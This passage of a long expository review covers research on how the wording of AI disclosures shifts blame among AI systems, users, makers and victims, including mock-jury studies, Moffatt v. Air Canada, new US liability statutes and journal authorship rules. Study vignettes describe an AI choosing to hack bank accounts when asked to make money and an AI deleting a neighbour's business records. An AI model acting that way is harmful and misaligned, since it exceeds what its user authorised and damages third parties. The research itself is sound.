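The AI's rating barely differed between the two versions, and the company's differed in the opposite direction from the one expected. The AI's average rating made up 30 percent of the three averages combined in one version and 31 percent in the other. However, the study was too small to rule out a real effect. Based on the spread of the answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of agentive wording is about −12 to +13 points for the AI and about −5 to +11 for the company.

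The title's claim comes from an ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the ratings and estimates what makes a higher one more likely. Petersen and Almor relied on this rather than on the averages because the ratings were so scattered. Sixteen students gave the AI exactly 0, twelve gave it 50 and eleven gave it 100, so an average of 49 describes few of them. The researchers also let the effect of the wording depend on how much experience with AI each student reported. Most reported very little, with a median of 10 out of 100.

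The effect of wording on the AI's responsibility depended on how much experience students had with AI (interaction p = 0.032). Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agentive version, while more experienced students tended the other way. These opposite tendencies may have cancelled out, which would explain the nearly equal averages. If so, agentive wording raises the AI's share among people who have hardly used AI, but the data don't support a rise among readers in general. Experience itself seems to have mattered much more than wording. The quarter of students with the least experience rated the AI's responsibility at 60 on average, and the quarter with the most rated it at 34.

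The company's result is harder to accept. Petersen and Almor report that agentive wording lowered the company's responsibility for all students, and lowered it most for the experienced ones. In both of their models the effect of switching from one version to the other has the form

effect = w + k × E,

where E is a student's experience (on a logarithmic scale), w is the effect when E is zero, and k is how much the effect changes as E grows. The estimates of w and k have the same signs for the AI and for the company:

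| Rating | w (z value) | k (z value) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's responsibility | −1.86 | +2.13 |
| Company's responsibility | −2.01 | +2.42 |

A z value can be read much like a t value. For the AI, the published interpretation makes sense if the switch is from the agentive to the instrument version. Inexperienced students then hold the AI less responsible after the instrument version, and this difference shrinks and reverses as experience grows. If the company's row is read the same way, inexperienced students held the company *more* responsible after the agentive version, and only experienced students held it less responsible. If the switch in the company's model went in the opposite direction, agentive wording did lower the company's responsibility among inexperienced students, but the effect faded with experience instead of growing. Neither reading matches the published description. Unless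 one of the signs is a misprint, the claim that agentive wording makes every kind of reader hold the company less responsible doesn't follow from these numbers.

Even the result for the AI is based on only 122 people, which is few for a main effect, let alone an interaction. The researchers had no prior estimate of the effect to plan with, so they stopped recruiting when the measured effect size had changed very little over 15 consecutive participants. That stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because adding one person to a sample of more than a hundred will hardly change even an inaccurate estimate.

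The contrast in wording is also weaker than it seems, because "was generated by Dr A.I." still names the AI as the doer, at the end of the sentence. In addition, only one version calls the advice an error. A pair of texts without these two problems might produce a larger effect or none.

### What later experiments found

Follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 has produced mixed results. Petersen (2025) reports in a doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, that agentive wording can raise an AI's perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. Such wording can also help readers process a sentence in which an AI is the subject of a verb that normally takes a living subject. These results suggest that the Dr. A.I. finding was not just due to chance in one small sample, at least for the AI's own share of responsibility.

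*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, describes an experiment with a very similar story and a different result. In the story, an adviser on a healthcare platform gives a user wrong medical advice, and the user loses money. Participants read about an AI adviser described in humanlike terms, an AI adviser described in mechanical terms, or a human adviser. The choice between humanlike and mechanical terms had no significant effect on blame, but participants blamed the human adviser significantly less than the AI. Participants with a more positive attitude toward AI also blamed the adviser less.

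The effect was also close to zero in the largest recent test. Hou and colleagues had people read articles that described AI in humanlike or plain language and judge twelve short stories of AI-related harm, six before the reading and six after. In one story, which is nearly the same as the parks memo, a city employee uses an AI system to summarize residents' comments for a memo on the supply budget and misses a mistake in the summary, so the office orders too much of one item. For each story, participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI from most to least responsible, with no ties.

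Across both kinds of technology, the evidence favored the language having no effect on the rank of the developer, the user or the AI. For the articles on language models alone, it favored no effect on the developer's rank but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about disclosures. First, Hou and her colleagues put the humanlike language in background articles, not in the stories of harm, so participants were more like council members who had read a magazine article about AI the week before than like council members looking at the foot of the memo. Second, these rankings may be hard to change with any kind of reading. Even after the articles that warned of catastrophe, the evidence favored no change in how people ranked users and developers, so the measure might well miss the effect of a few verbs.

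### People blame a "tool" if it is AI

An analyst might write "AI tool" to keep the blame on people, expecting readers to treat the software like a calculator. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested whether people reason that way about a very basic AI system, a driving assistant that warns the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In the main study, 746 people read a story in which the assistant was active or inactive and the driver crashed or avoided a crash. They then rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible.

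After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower with an active assistant than with an inactive one, and the assistant's 47 points higher. When there was no crash, the differences were 43 and 137 points. Participants held the driver less responsible even though a driver who gets a warning knows more and arguably has less excuse, and even though they consistently agreed that the assistant was a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

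People were much readier to praise the assistant than to blame it. They rated an active assistant's responsibility 86 points higher when a crash was avoided than when one happened, and they rated it about as responsible as the driver for the avoided crash. One possible explanation Longin and colleagues give comes from earlier research, which found that people also see human advisers as more in control when things turn out well. They also suggest that people may apply a stricter standard for what counts as a moral agent when harm has occurred.

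In a follow-up study, 194 people read the same crash stories without the AI label. They rated an active device no more responsible than an inactive one. The driver's responsibility rating was 17 points lower when the device was active. The 95 percent interval for that difference, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero, but the difference was not significant in the main statistical model. People may excuse a driver a little for relying on any warning system, but hold the system responsible only if it is AI.

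This comparison is between two separate studies, and the word "AI" also gives readers information about the system. They may suppose that an AI assistant interprets the road and could have interpreted it better, whereas a simple sensor just goes off. Still, the result suggests that adding "tool" to make "AI tool" may do little to cancel whatever "AI" brings to mind. Longin and colleagues never varied the word "assistant", but they doubt that it drove their results, since people rated the system as tool-like anyway. Evidently, people can call something a tool and still hold it responsible more easily than one would expect.

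Some people refuse to blame an AI, however it is described. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, on harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants blamed the developers and users heavily. How much they blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as the humans, while the rest did not blame it. When the AI gave an openly discriminatory reason, such as the person's race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI.

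This may be why so many students gave Dr. A.I. exactly 0 while others gave it 100. If a large part of the audience has already decided that software can't be at fault, changing the verb won't change how much they blame it, and any average effect must come from the rest. Lima and colleagues also tried to make an AI system seem more or less autonomous, to see whether blame would follow, but they didn't change how autonomous people thought it was, which suggests that the impression agentive wording is supposed to create is hard to produce.

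### When the AI chooses the harmful step

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how far blame moves when the facts change. Its five experiments use a story in which money disappears from bank accounts. In the basic version, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the AI does it by hacking the accounts. Fifty people rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The AI received 78 and the user 45.

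The next experiments varied who decided what, and then swapped the roles of the person and the AI. The average blame was as follows:

| What happened | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Person asked for money, AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI told the person to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
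| AI asked for money, person chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

Blame shifts most between the first two rows, when the AI rather than the user picks the harmful method. The user's blame falls by 37 points and the AI's rises by 26. Letting the AI choose the goal as well changes nothing further. People therefore seem to care more about who chose the harmful step than about how autonomous the AI is overall. They also blame a person who chose hacking (94) more than an AI that made the same choice (74).

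Participants also distinguished between cause and blame, as one would expect from the theory of blame. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the AI's causal role at 62 but its blame at 47.

These results come from changing the described facts, so they don't directly measure the effect of wording. But changing a single fact, who chose the method, changed blame by dozens of points, whereas changing the wording changed Dr. A.I.'s average responsibility by less than 1 point and the company's by less than 3. The practical risk is that a disclosure's wording suggests such a fact. "Drafted by my AI assistant" could wrongly suggest that the AI decided how to calculate the maintenance bill. The idea that wording shifts blame by suggesting facts fits the stronger effect in the experiment on AI art, where the agent version described the AI as acting independently.

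One of Carro and Lagnado's experiments comes closer to a change of wording. They retold the basic story with the AI in two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The bank accounts met the same fate, but the user's blame dropped from 50 to 28, while the language model got 70 and the agentic tool 79. Participants had no fixed total to divide, so they could blame both parts of the AI without blaming the user less. Carro and Lagnado suggest that naming more contributors makes each one look less decisive. The comparison calls for some caution because it uses different participants from an earlier experiment, and the longer story also explained in more detail how the AI worked. Still, a disclosure that lists the model, the plug-in and the spreadsheet add-on separately might reduce the analyst's blame more than any role label would.

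### Why the maker's share might go either way

On balance, the evidence suggests that people blame an AI slightly more when the wording presents it as an agent, though some studies found no significant effect. The two best-known experiments contradict each other on how much blame the maker gets. In one, participants held the technologist behind the AI art more responsible when the AI seemed like an agent. In the other, by Petersen and Almor, they held the maker, Health A.I., less responsible.

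The Health A.I. result is so doubtful that it may not contradict the art experiment at all. The company's average was slightly higher in the agentive version, which if anything agrees with the art experiment. The kind of outcome is also unlikely to explain any contradiction. One story ended in death and the other in a sale or a fine, but Epstein and colleagues detected no difference between good and bad outcomes in how their descriptions affected judgments of the technologist.

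If both results are real, the most promising explanation is that the two makers had different roles. The technologist wrote an algorithm that somebody else used, while Health A.I. built Dr. A.I. and also operated it by offering it to patients. As an operator, the company resembles the artist, who used the AI and also lost responsibility. Agentive wording may take responsibility from whoever would otherwise be the doer. That was the artist in the tool version of the art story and, as far as it was anyone other than the AI, the company in the instrument version of the Dr. A.I. story.

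There must be a further reason why the builder gets more blame. It may be foresight, which is one of the path model's grounds for blame. The more an AI seems to act by itself, the less its user can foresee, and the more it seems to matter who gave it its abilities. Carro and Lagnado found some support for this when they added a developer to the bank story. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the theft than the user was. They also blamed the developer much more than the AI (78 versus 49).

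Adding the developer to the story reduced the user's blame, especially when the AI chose to hack, but left the AI's blame largely unchanged. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human in the story changes how people judge the other humans, but not how they judge the machine. If that holds more widely, blame shifts between the maker and the user more than between either of them and the AI. But in this experiment the developer had clearly done something wrong and the user had left the AI unsupervised, so it can't show how merely naming the maker in a disclosure would affect blame.

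The other studies are compatible with a split between builders and operators but don't establish it. In the Vanderbilt experiment, participants who credited the AI adviser with deeper humanlike qualities blamed the platform less, as one would expect if blame shifts from operators to their software. But this is a correlation among people who chose their own answers. Hou and colleagues found no change in blame for the "developer or deployer", but this category combines the two roles, so more blame for builders and less for operators could cancel out.

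A direct test would name the AI's maker, its operator and its user as three separate parties, keep the AI's actions identical, and change only which of them is the subject of the key sentence. If the explanation is right, changing "drafted with an AI tool" to "drafted by my AI assistant" in the parks memo would take a little blame from the analyst, who is the implied drafter in the first wording, and leave the maker with as much as before or slightly more. A software company that offers budget memos to cities through its own chatbot would be in the analyst's position, so it would have something to gain from writing "the AI made a mistake", and the maker of the underlying model would have reason to object.

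## What happens to blame placed on an AI that cannot be liable

When a company writes "the AI made a mistake", it blames something that cannot pay damages or lose a job. Readers who accept this can keep blaming the AI, in which case nobody answers for the mistake, or they can blame a person or a company instead. A court cannot hold an AI system liable, so a legal claim has to be made against a person or a company.

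Many people want to punish AI systems even though the systems cannot be liable. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about harm done by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Yet participants tended to doubt that punishment would deter a machine or serve as retribution. They also opposed letting AI systems own assets, which a system would need to compensate anyone.

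Some participants read that the machine was "completely autonomous" and others that a human supervised it. They held autonomous machines and other parties, such as the manufacturer, more responsible, and the machines' supervisors less responsible. That fits the idea that blame moves from operators to makers when an AI seems to act by itself. But the two descriptions state different facts, so this is not a wording effect.

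### Jurors who lose the option of blaming the AI

Nguyen and colleagues tested whom people blame when they can no longer blame the AI. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors and preregistered their hypotheses. The jurors first learned a simplified legal test, under which conduct counts as fault if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen that kind of harm.

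Each juror then judged two of four stories, all with a loss of $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice with AI and other software and shares the recordings. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI system's warning to see a doctor, adds a fast that his friend recommended, and ends up in the hospital.
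- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbor's business records from their shared server.

Every story had a victim, a user and a deployer. The deployer had also developed the system, so the experiment can't separate blame for developing it from blame for deploying it. Jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among these three and the AI. After learning that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they divided it all again among the other three. They could see their earlier answers, so a changed figure was probably deliberate.

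Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in 97 of 389 verdicts, counting each juror's division of fault in one story as a verdict. It received some fault in 40 percent of verdicts on the manuscript and 37 percent on the lost data, but only 16 percent on the kidnapping and 10 percent on the diet. The researchers wrote the manuscript and lost-data stories so that the deployer helped cause the harm, and the other two so that the deployer did not.

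One juror blamed the AI instead of the deployer, giving the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and leaving the deployer out because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror blamed both, giving the AI 35 percent but adding that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI did not blame it noticeably more. The AI's average share of fault correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and both estimates are compatible with zero. This is some evidence against the theory that wording shifts blame by making an AI seem more like an agent. But jurors rated the chatbots they use in daily life, not the systems in the stories, and the two-question measure of agency was not very reliable.

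### Why the estimate of leakage runs from 27 to 73 percent

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases in which the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. How often this happened depends on what one counts as no leakage. Three jurors who judged the manuscript story show the difference. All of them began with 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI, and then divided the fault again like this:

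| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | no | no |
| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | yes | no |
| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | yes | yes |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share:

absolute leakage = victim's gain + user's gain = AI's former share − deployer's gain.

Juror A's answer has no leaked blame. Juror B's has 8 points of it, because the deployer gained only 7 of the 15 points. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. The leaked blame went to the victim alone in 23 verdicts, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17.

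The proportional measure assumes instead that everyone's share should grow by the same factor. If the AI had a percent of the fault and another party had s percent, the expected new share is

100 × s / (100 − a).

For these jurors that gives about 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user, which is exactly what Juror B chose. Juror C gave the deployer 17 points less than expected. Leakage of this kind occurred in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 percent. (Two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI drop out, because they leave no proportions to preserve.)

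The two percentages add up to 100 only by coincidence, because every verdict that leaks by the proportional measure also leaks by the absolute one. In the about 45 verdicts that leak only by the absolute measure, the deployer either took over only part of the AI's share or had no fault to begin with and gained none.

The absolute standard has legal support because an employer is usually liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19 percent to an employee and 45 percent to the employer, and the court added the two shares to get 64 percent. A company that calls its AI an "employee" may hope to distance itself from the AI's mistakes, but if courts took the word literally, the company would owe more. The proportional standard, by which Juror B did nothing unusual, also has precedents. When one party cannot pay, American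 courts and statutes mostly divide its share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. In one California case, shares of 10 and 40 percent became 20 and 80.

The 73 percent is therefore best read as how often the deployer avoided part of the AI's share of the blame, and the 27 percent as how often jurors singled out the victim or the user for blame. The 73 percent also includes the two stories in which the deployer had not helped cause the harm, so jurors had good reason to blame someone else. Based on the published percentages, about 25 of the 97 verdicts came from those stories. Even if the deployer avoided part of the AI's share in all 25, it also did so in 46 of the other 72, or 64 percent.

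Some jurors might have changed their answers even if the AI had still been available to blame. No comparison group divided the fault a second time under that condition, so it is unclear how many would have. The revised shares tended to follow the path model, however. In the second round, a party with more of the model's grounds for blame, such as both an obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm, got at least as much fault as a party with fewer in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random.

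### What the victim can lose

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an outside consultant wrote the parks memo with an AI system, the wrong figure cost the city $100,000, and the city sued. If the jury could assign fault to anyone, including the AI, it would put 40 points on the consultant, 40 on the company behind the system, 20 on the AI and none on the city. Because the AI cannot be liable, the jury has to reassign its 20 points. It could give them all to the company. Or it could decide that the city should have compared the memo with its own accounts, and give 10 points to the city and 10 to the consultant.

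| Illustration | All 20 points to the company | 10 to the city, 10 to the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of city / company / consultant | 0 / 60 / 40 | 10 / 40 / 50 |
| City receives under comparative negligence | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| City receives under contributory negligence | $100,000 | $0 |

Comparative negligence reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Contributory negligence, an older rule still used in a few states, gives nothing to a victim who was even slightly at fault. Ten percentage points of blame shifted to the city cost it $10,000 under comparative negligence and all of its compensation under contributory negligence.

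Shifting blame to the user can also hurt the victim, because under proportionate liability each defendant owes only its own share. If the consultant is bankrupt and comparative negligence applies, the city collects $60,000 in the first case and $40,000 in the second. Joint and several liability would let the city collect the full $100,000 in the first case, or $90,000 in the second, from the company. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. It would not help in the 23 verdicts where blame shifted only to the victim.

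In the last part of the experiment, jurors learned how such rules work and saw on screen how much the victim would receive under each division of fault. Two-thirds were assigned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence. These jurors could have adjusted the fault to get the victim paid, but only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold after they saw the amounts, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only rules without a threshold. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for the victim to receive something, and otherwise repeated the same reasons as before.

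### What this could mean for disclosures

Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording of their stories. Jurors blamed the AI more often in the data-loss story, which has it "assume" that old records are irrelevant and delete them, than in the kidnapping story, which calls it a "tool". The stories differ in so many facts that this difference in blame is no evidence about the effect of the wording.

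The link to disclosure is therefore an inference. If agentive wording enlarges the AI's share, for which the evidence is weak, there is more blame to redistribute. The discloser gains only if not all of that extra blame returns to them. Suppose, in the same illustration, that writing "drafted by my AI assistant" moves 5 points from the consultant to the AI, leaving the consultant with 35, the company with 40 and the AI with 25. If the company takes over the AI's share, the consultant has 35 points instead of 40. If the jury increases both shares in proportion, the consultant has 47 instead of 50. If the jury gives the AI's whole share to the consultant, the consultant has 60 with either wording.

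Outside court, readers don't have to divide the blame a second time. Council members who assign software one-fifth of the blame for a bad memo can leave that share with the software, and may reprimand the analyst less severely. Agentive wording could therefore protect a discloser better in a council meeting than in front of a jury. The experiment can't test this, because the shares of blame that jurors assigned always had to add up to 100.

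### The nearest human

The leakage of blame to users resembles a pattern that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes in responses to accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology, which continues to look faultless.

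One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports still focused on the pilots' confusion.

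The automation had been described as clever, but that did not shift the blame to it. In 1986 a press report on the Airbus A320, an earlier plane with similar computerized controls, quoted an expert who promised that it would be "smart enough to protect the airplane" from the pilot's mistakes. Elish argues that people consider automation better than humans until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to have been better. If she is right, a disclosure that makes an AI sound capable could leave its user with as much blame, or more.

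The pattern is not universal. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry. By contrast, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported in their preliminary findings that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled.

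Elish chose well-known accidents and studied how people talked about them, so her cases show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. Experiments on self-driving cars have produced conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues report that Awad and colleagues found people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more. In the mock-jury experiment, the user, who was the nearest human, gained more than a proportional share of the blame in only 16 of 95 verdicts, and the victim did in 13.

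The analyst who wrote the parks memo is not obviously a moral crumple zone, because she had the accounts on her desk and chose to skim the draft. If her managers had told her to produce 30 memos a day with the model, her position would be much closer to that of the pilots. A line such as "drafted by my AI assistant" mentions only her and the AI, so readers can't tell which situation she was in.

### Blaming the AI in court

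In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it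 accurate. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, for a total of 812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal also placed no blame on Moffatt for not checking one part of the website against another. The city in the illustration could make a similar argument against the consultant, but a city with its own accounts is better able to notice a mistake than a bereaved traveler.

California has since enacted a related rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

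The California rule removes the AI as a possible target of blame without settling who should be blamed instead, roughly as the researchers did between the first and second rounds of the mock-jury experiment. A company can still argue that the user gave careless instructions or that the victim ignored a warning, and if real jurors behave like the mock jurors, some of them will agree. The statute also covers only what defendants argue in lawsuits, so a company can still tell its customers that "the AI made a mistake".

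Colorado has gone further for discrimination claims over decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters that an automated system materially influenced. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, developers and deployers share the fault for such decisions made from January 1, 2027, according to how much each contributed. Using the technology does not excuse them, and the act gives no new grounds for assigning fault to the person who sues. But it also creates no new joint and several liability, so a victim may still not recover the full amount if one of the companies cannot pay. The European Union has chosen differently, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. For AI products released from December 9, 2026, companies can be liable for defects without proof of negligence, and when several are liable for the same damage, each can owe the full amount.

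Nguyen and colleagues left the split of liability between developer and deployer out of their experiment because companies can usually settle it by contract. The Colorado act mostly prevents this for discrimination claims by voiding clauses that would make one company cover liability for the other's conduct. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also highlights this change. The companies can still buy insurance.

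A developer's words can affect its liability under the Colorado act. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. A company that advertises its software for screening job applicants is more exposed to liability than one that never offered it for that purpose. Calling the software a "tool" or a "teammate" would not change that exposure, because liability depends on the uses the developer offered the system for.

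## Credit and responsibility when an AI is called a coauthor

"Coauthor" differs from "tool" and "teammate" because publishers already have rules about who can be one. In research, being listed as an author earns a person credit that counts toward jobs, promotions and grants, and commits them to answer for the work. A language model can supply ideas and text but can't make that commitment, so whether it can be a coauthor depends on whether an author can receive credit without being answerable for the work.

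### Why journals refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) ties the two together explicitly. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
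- final approval of the published version
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity

People who meet only some of the ICMJE's authorship criteria belong in the acknowledgments. Writing assistance alone doesn't make a person an author, so a language model that only polishes the English gets the same treatment as a human editor. But the ICMJE treats people and AI differently when they supply an idea. It wants every person who makes a substantial contribution to have the chance to review and approve the draft, so that nobody can keep a colleague off the byline by not showing her the manuscript. It doesn't give chatbots that chance, because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work".

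The Committee on Publication Ethics, or COPE (2023), which sets ethical standards for journals, gives the same reason and adds that an AI can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and license agreements because it is not a legal entity. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Every policy that Purdy compared in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* also rules out AI authors.

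A journal can refuse AI authors and still accept AI text, although people often confuse the two policies. In November 2023, the Science family of journals dropped a ban on AI-written text and figures, provided that authors acknowledged them. Times Higher Education reported the change under the headline *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), but the journals still did not accept ChatGPT as an author.

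Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, objects that COPE's main reason for excluding AI authors would also exclude many humans. A data analyst on a large medical study may barely understand the hypothesis, and in some studies nobody can vouch for the whole paper. Journals list these people as authors anyway. Levy sees three ways to make the rules consistent. Journals could drop accountability as a condition, and then some AIs may already qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would remove many humans and leave some papers with no author. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. Levy considers the third option the least disruptive, and it would still exclude AI because AI can't answer even for its own contribution.

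ICMJE's fourth condition may be easier to meet than this objection implies. It requires authors to make sure questions get investigated, and an analyst can agree to that without understanding the whole paper. Levy considers this reading and rejects it as too weak, since a research coordinator who took no part in the study could do the same. But the coordinator would fail the first condition, and an author has to meet all four. An AI fails even this weaker version of the fourth, because it can't commit to helping with an inquiry two years later and has no career to lose if it doesn't help. The objection also doesn't address COPE's legal reason.

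### What authors have to write instead

In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, that asks people to disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. They are asked to report help with writing in the acknowledgments, and AI use for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. COPE wants all of these uses disclosed in the methods or a similar section. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* asks more specifically which elements of the work the AI generated.

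Publishers have also changed which uses of AI authors must disclose. In 2025 *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a policy page of the publisher Springer Nature, exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure. The August 2026 edition of *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) puts extensive copy editing in an "amber" category, along with suggesting experimental methods and recommending statistical tests. Authors may use AI for these tasks if they oversee it, verify the results and disclose its use.

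ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct in some circumstances. Library Learning Space (2025) reported that COPE's retraction guidelines of September 2025 tell journals to retract work when they find misrepresentation, including undisclosed use of AI.

ICMJE and COPE don't prescribe a role label for the disclosure itself, but they call the AI a "tool" and ask how the authors used it, so authors naturally describe it as an instrument. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) has a typical disclosure, which says that its authors "used" four models "for writing assistance", verified the content and take full responsibility. This is clear if the AI only helped with the writing. If the AI had found the proof, "we used an AI tool for proof development" would also name the tool and the purpose, but readers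 would learn almost nothing about whose ideas they were reading.

### Less credit for good text, the same blame for bad text

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that people who use language models may deserve less credit for good results but still deserve blame for bad ones. Someone who uses little skill or effort to get a fine essay from a model has done little to be proud of. If the essay contains a harmful falsehood, she still chose to publish it and could have checked it.

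The argument works because credit depends heavily on effort and skill, while blame for a slip, on the path model, requires only that someone was obliged to prevent it and could have. The analyst who lets a model draft the parks memo puts in less effort, but it is still just as much her job to get the figures right.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues then studied public opinion in a preregistered experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore (*Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, 2024). Participants judged a person who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model personalized on the person's own earlier work, or without AI. For beneficial results, they generally gave more credit to users of the personalized model than to users of the standard one. For harmful results, the type of model did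 not significantly affect blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed users of either model more than people who had used no AI.

Credit therefore seems to depend more than blame does on how much of the person is in the text. However, finding a significant effect on credit and a non-significant effect on blame doesn't by itself show that the two effects differ. The study also changed the facts about the model, so it provides little evidence about wording. An analyst who trained a model on ten years of her own memos has contributed something that an analyst using an ordinary chatbot hasn't.

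Earlier experiments give mixed evidence for the asymmetry between credit and blame. In the study by Longin and colleagues, an active driving assistant reduced the responsibility attributed to the driver more for an avoided crash than for an actual one, which fits the asymmetry. In the AI art experiment, describing the AI as an agent reduced the artist's responsibility about equally for praise and for a fine, which does not fit it. The asymmetry is more convincing as an argument about what people deserve than as a general rule about how they judge each other.

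Where it does hold, it gives writers a reason to keep quiet. Suppose disclosing AI use lowers credit for good work by d points and leaves blame for bad work unchanged. If p is the chance that the work turns out well, then

expected cost of disclosing = p × d.

If d is 20, an invented figure, a writer whose work is good nine times out of ten loses an average of 18 points per piece, and a writer whose work is good half the time loses 10. Careful writers would therefore lose the most by disclosing AI use, unless someone found out that they hadn't disclosed it.

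Losing credit doesn't necessarily mean that the text is worse. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had researchers edit abstracts that came from either an AI or a human. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source then decided which to accept, and the source made no difference to their decisions. Readers who think less of a writer after a disclosure may only be judging how much of the work she did.

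### Writers who do not name the AI

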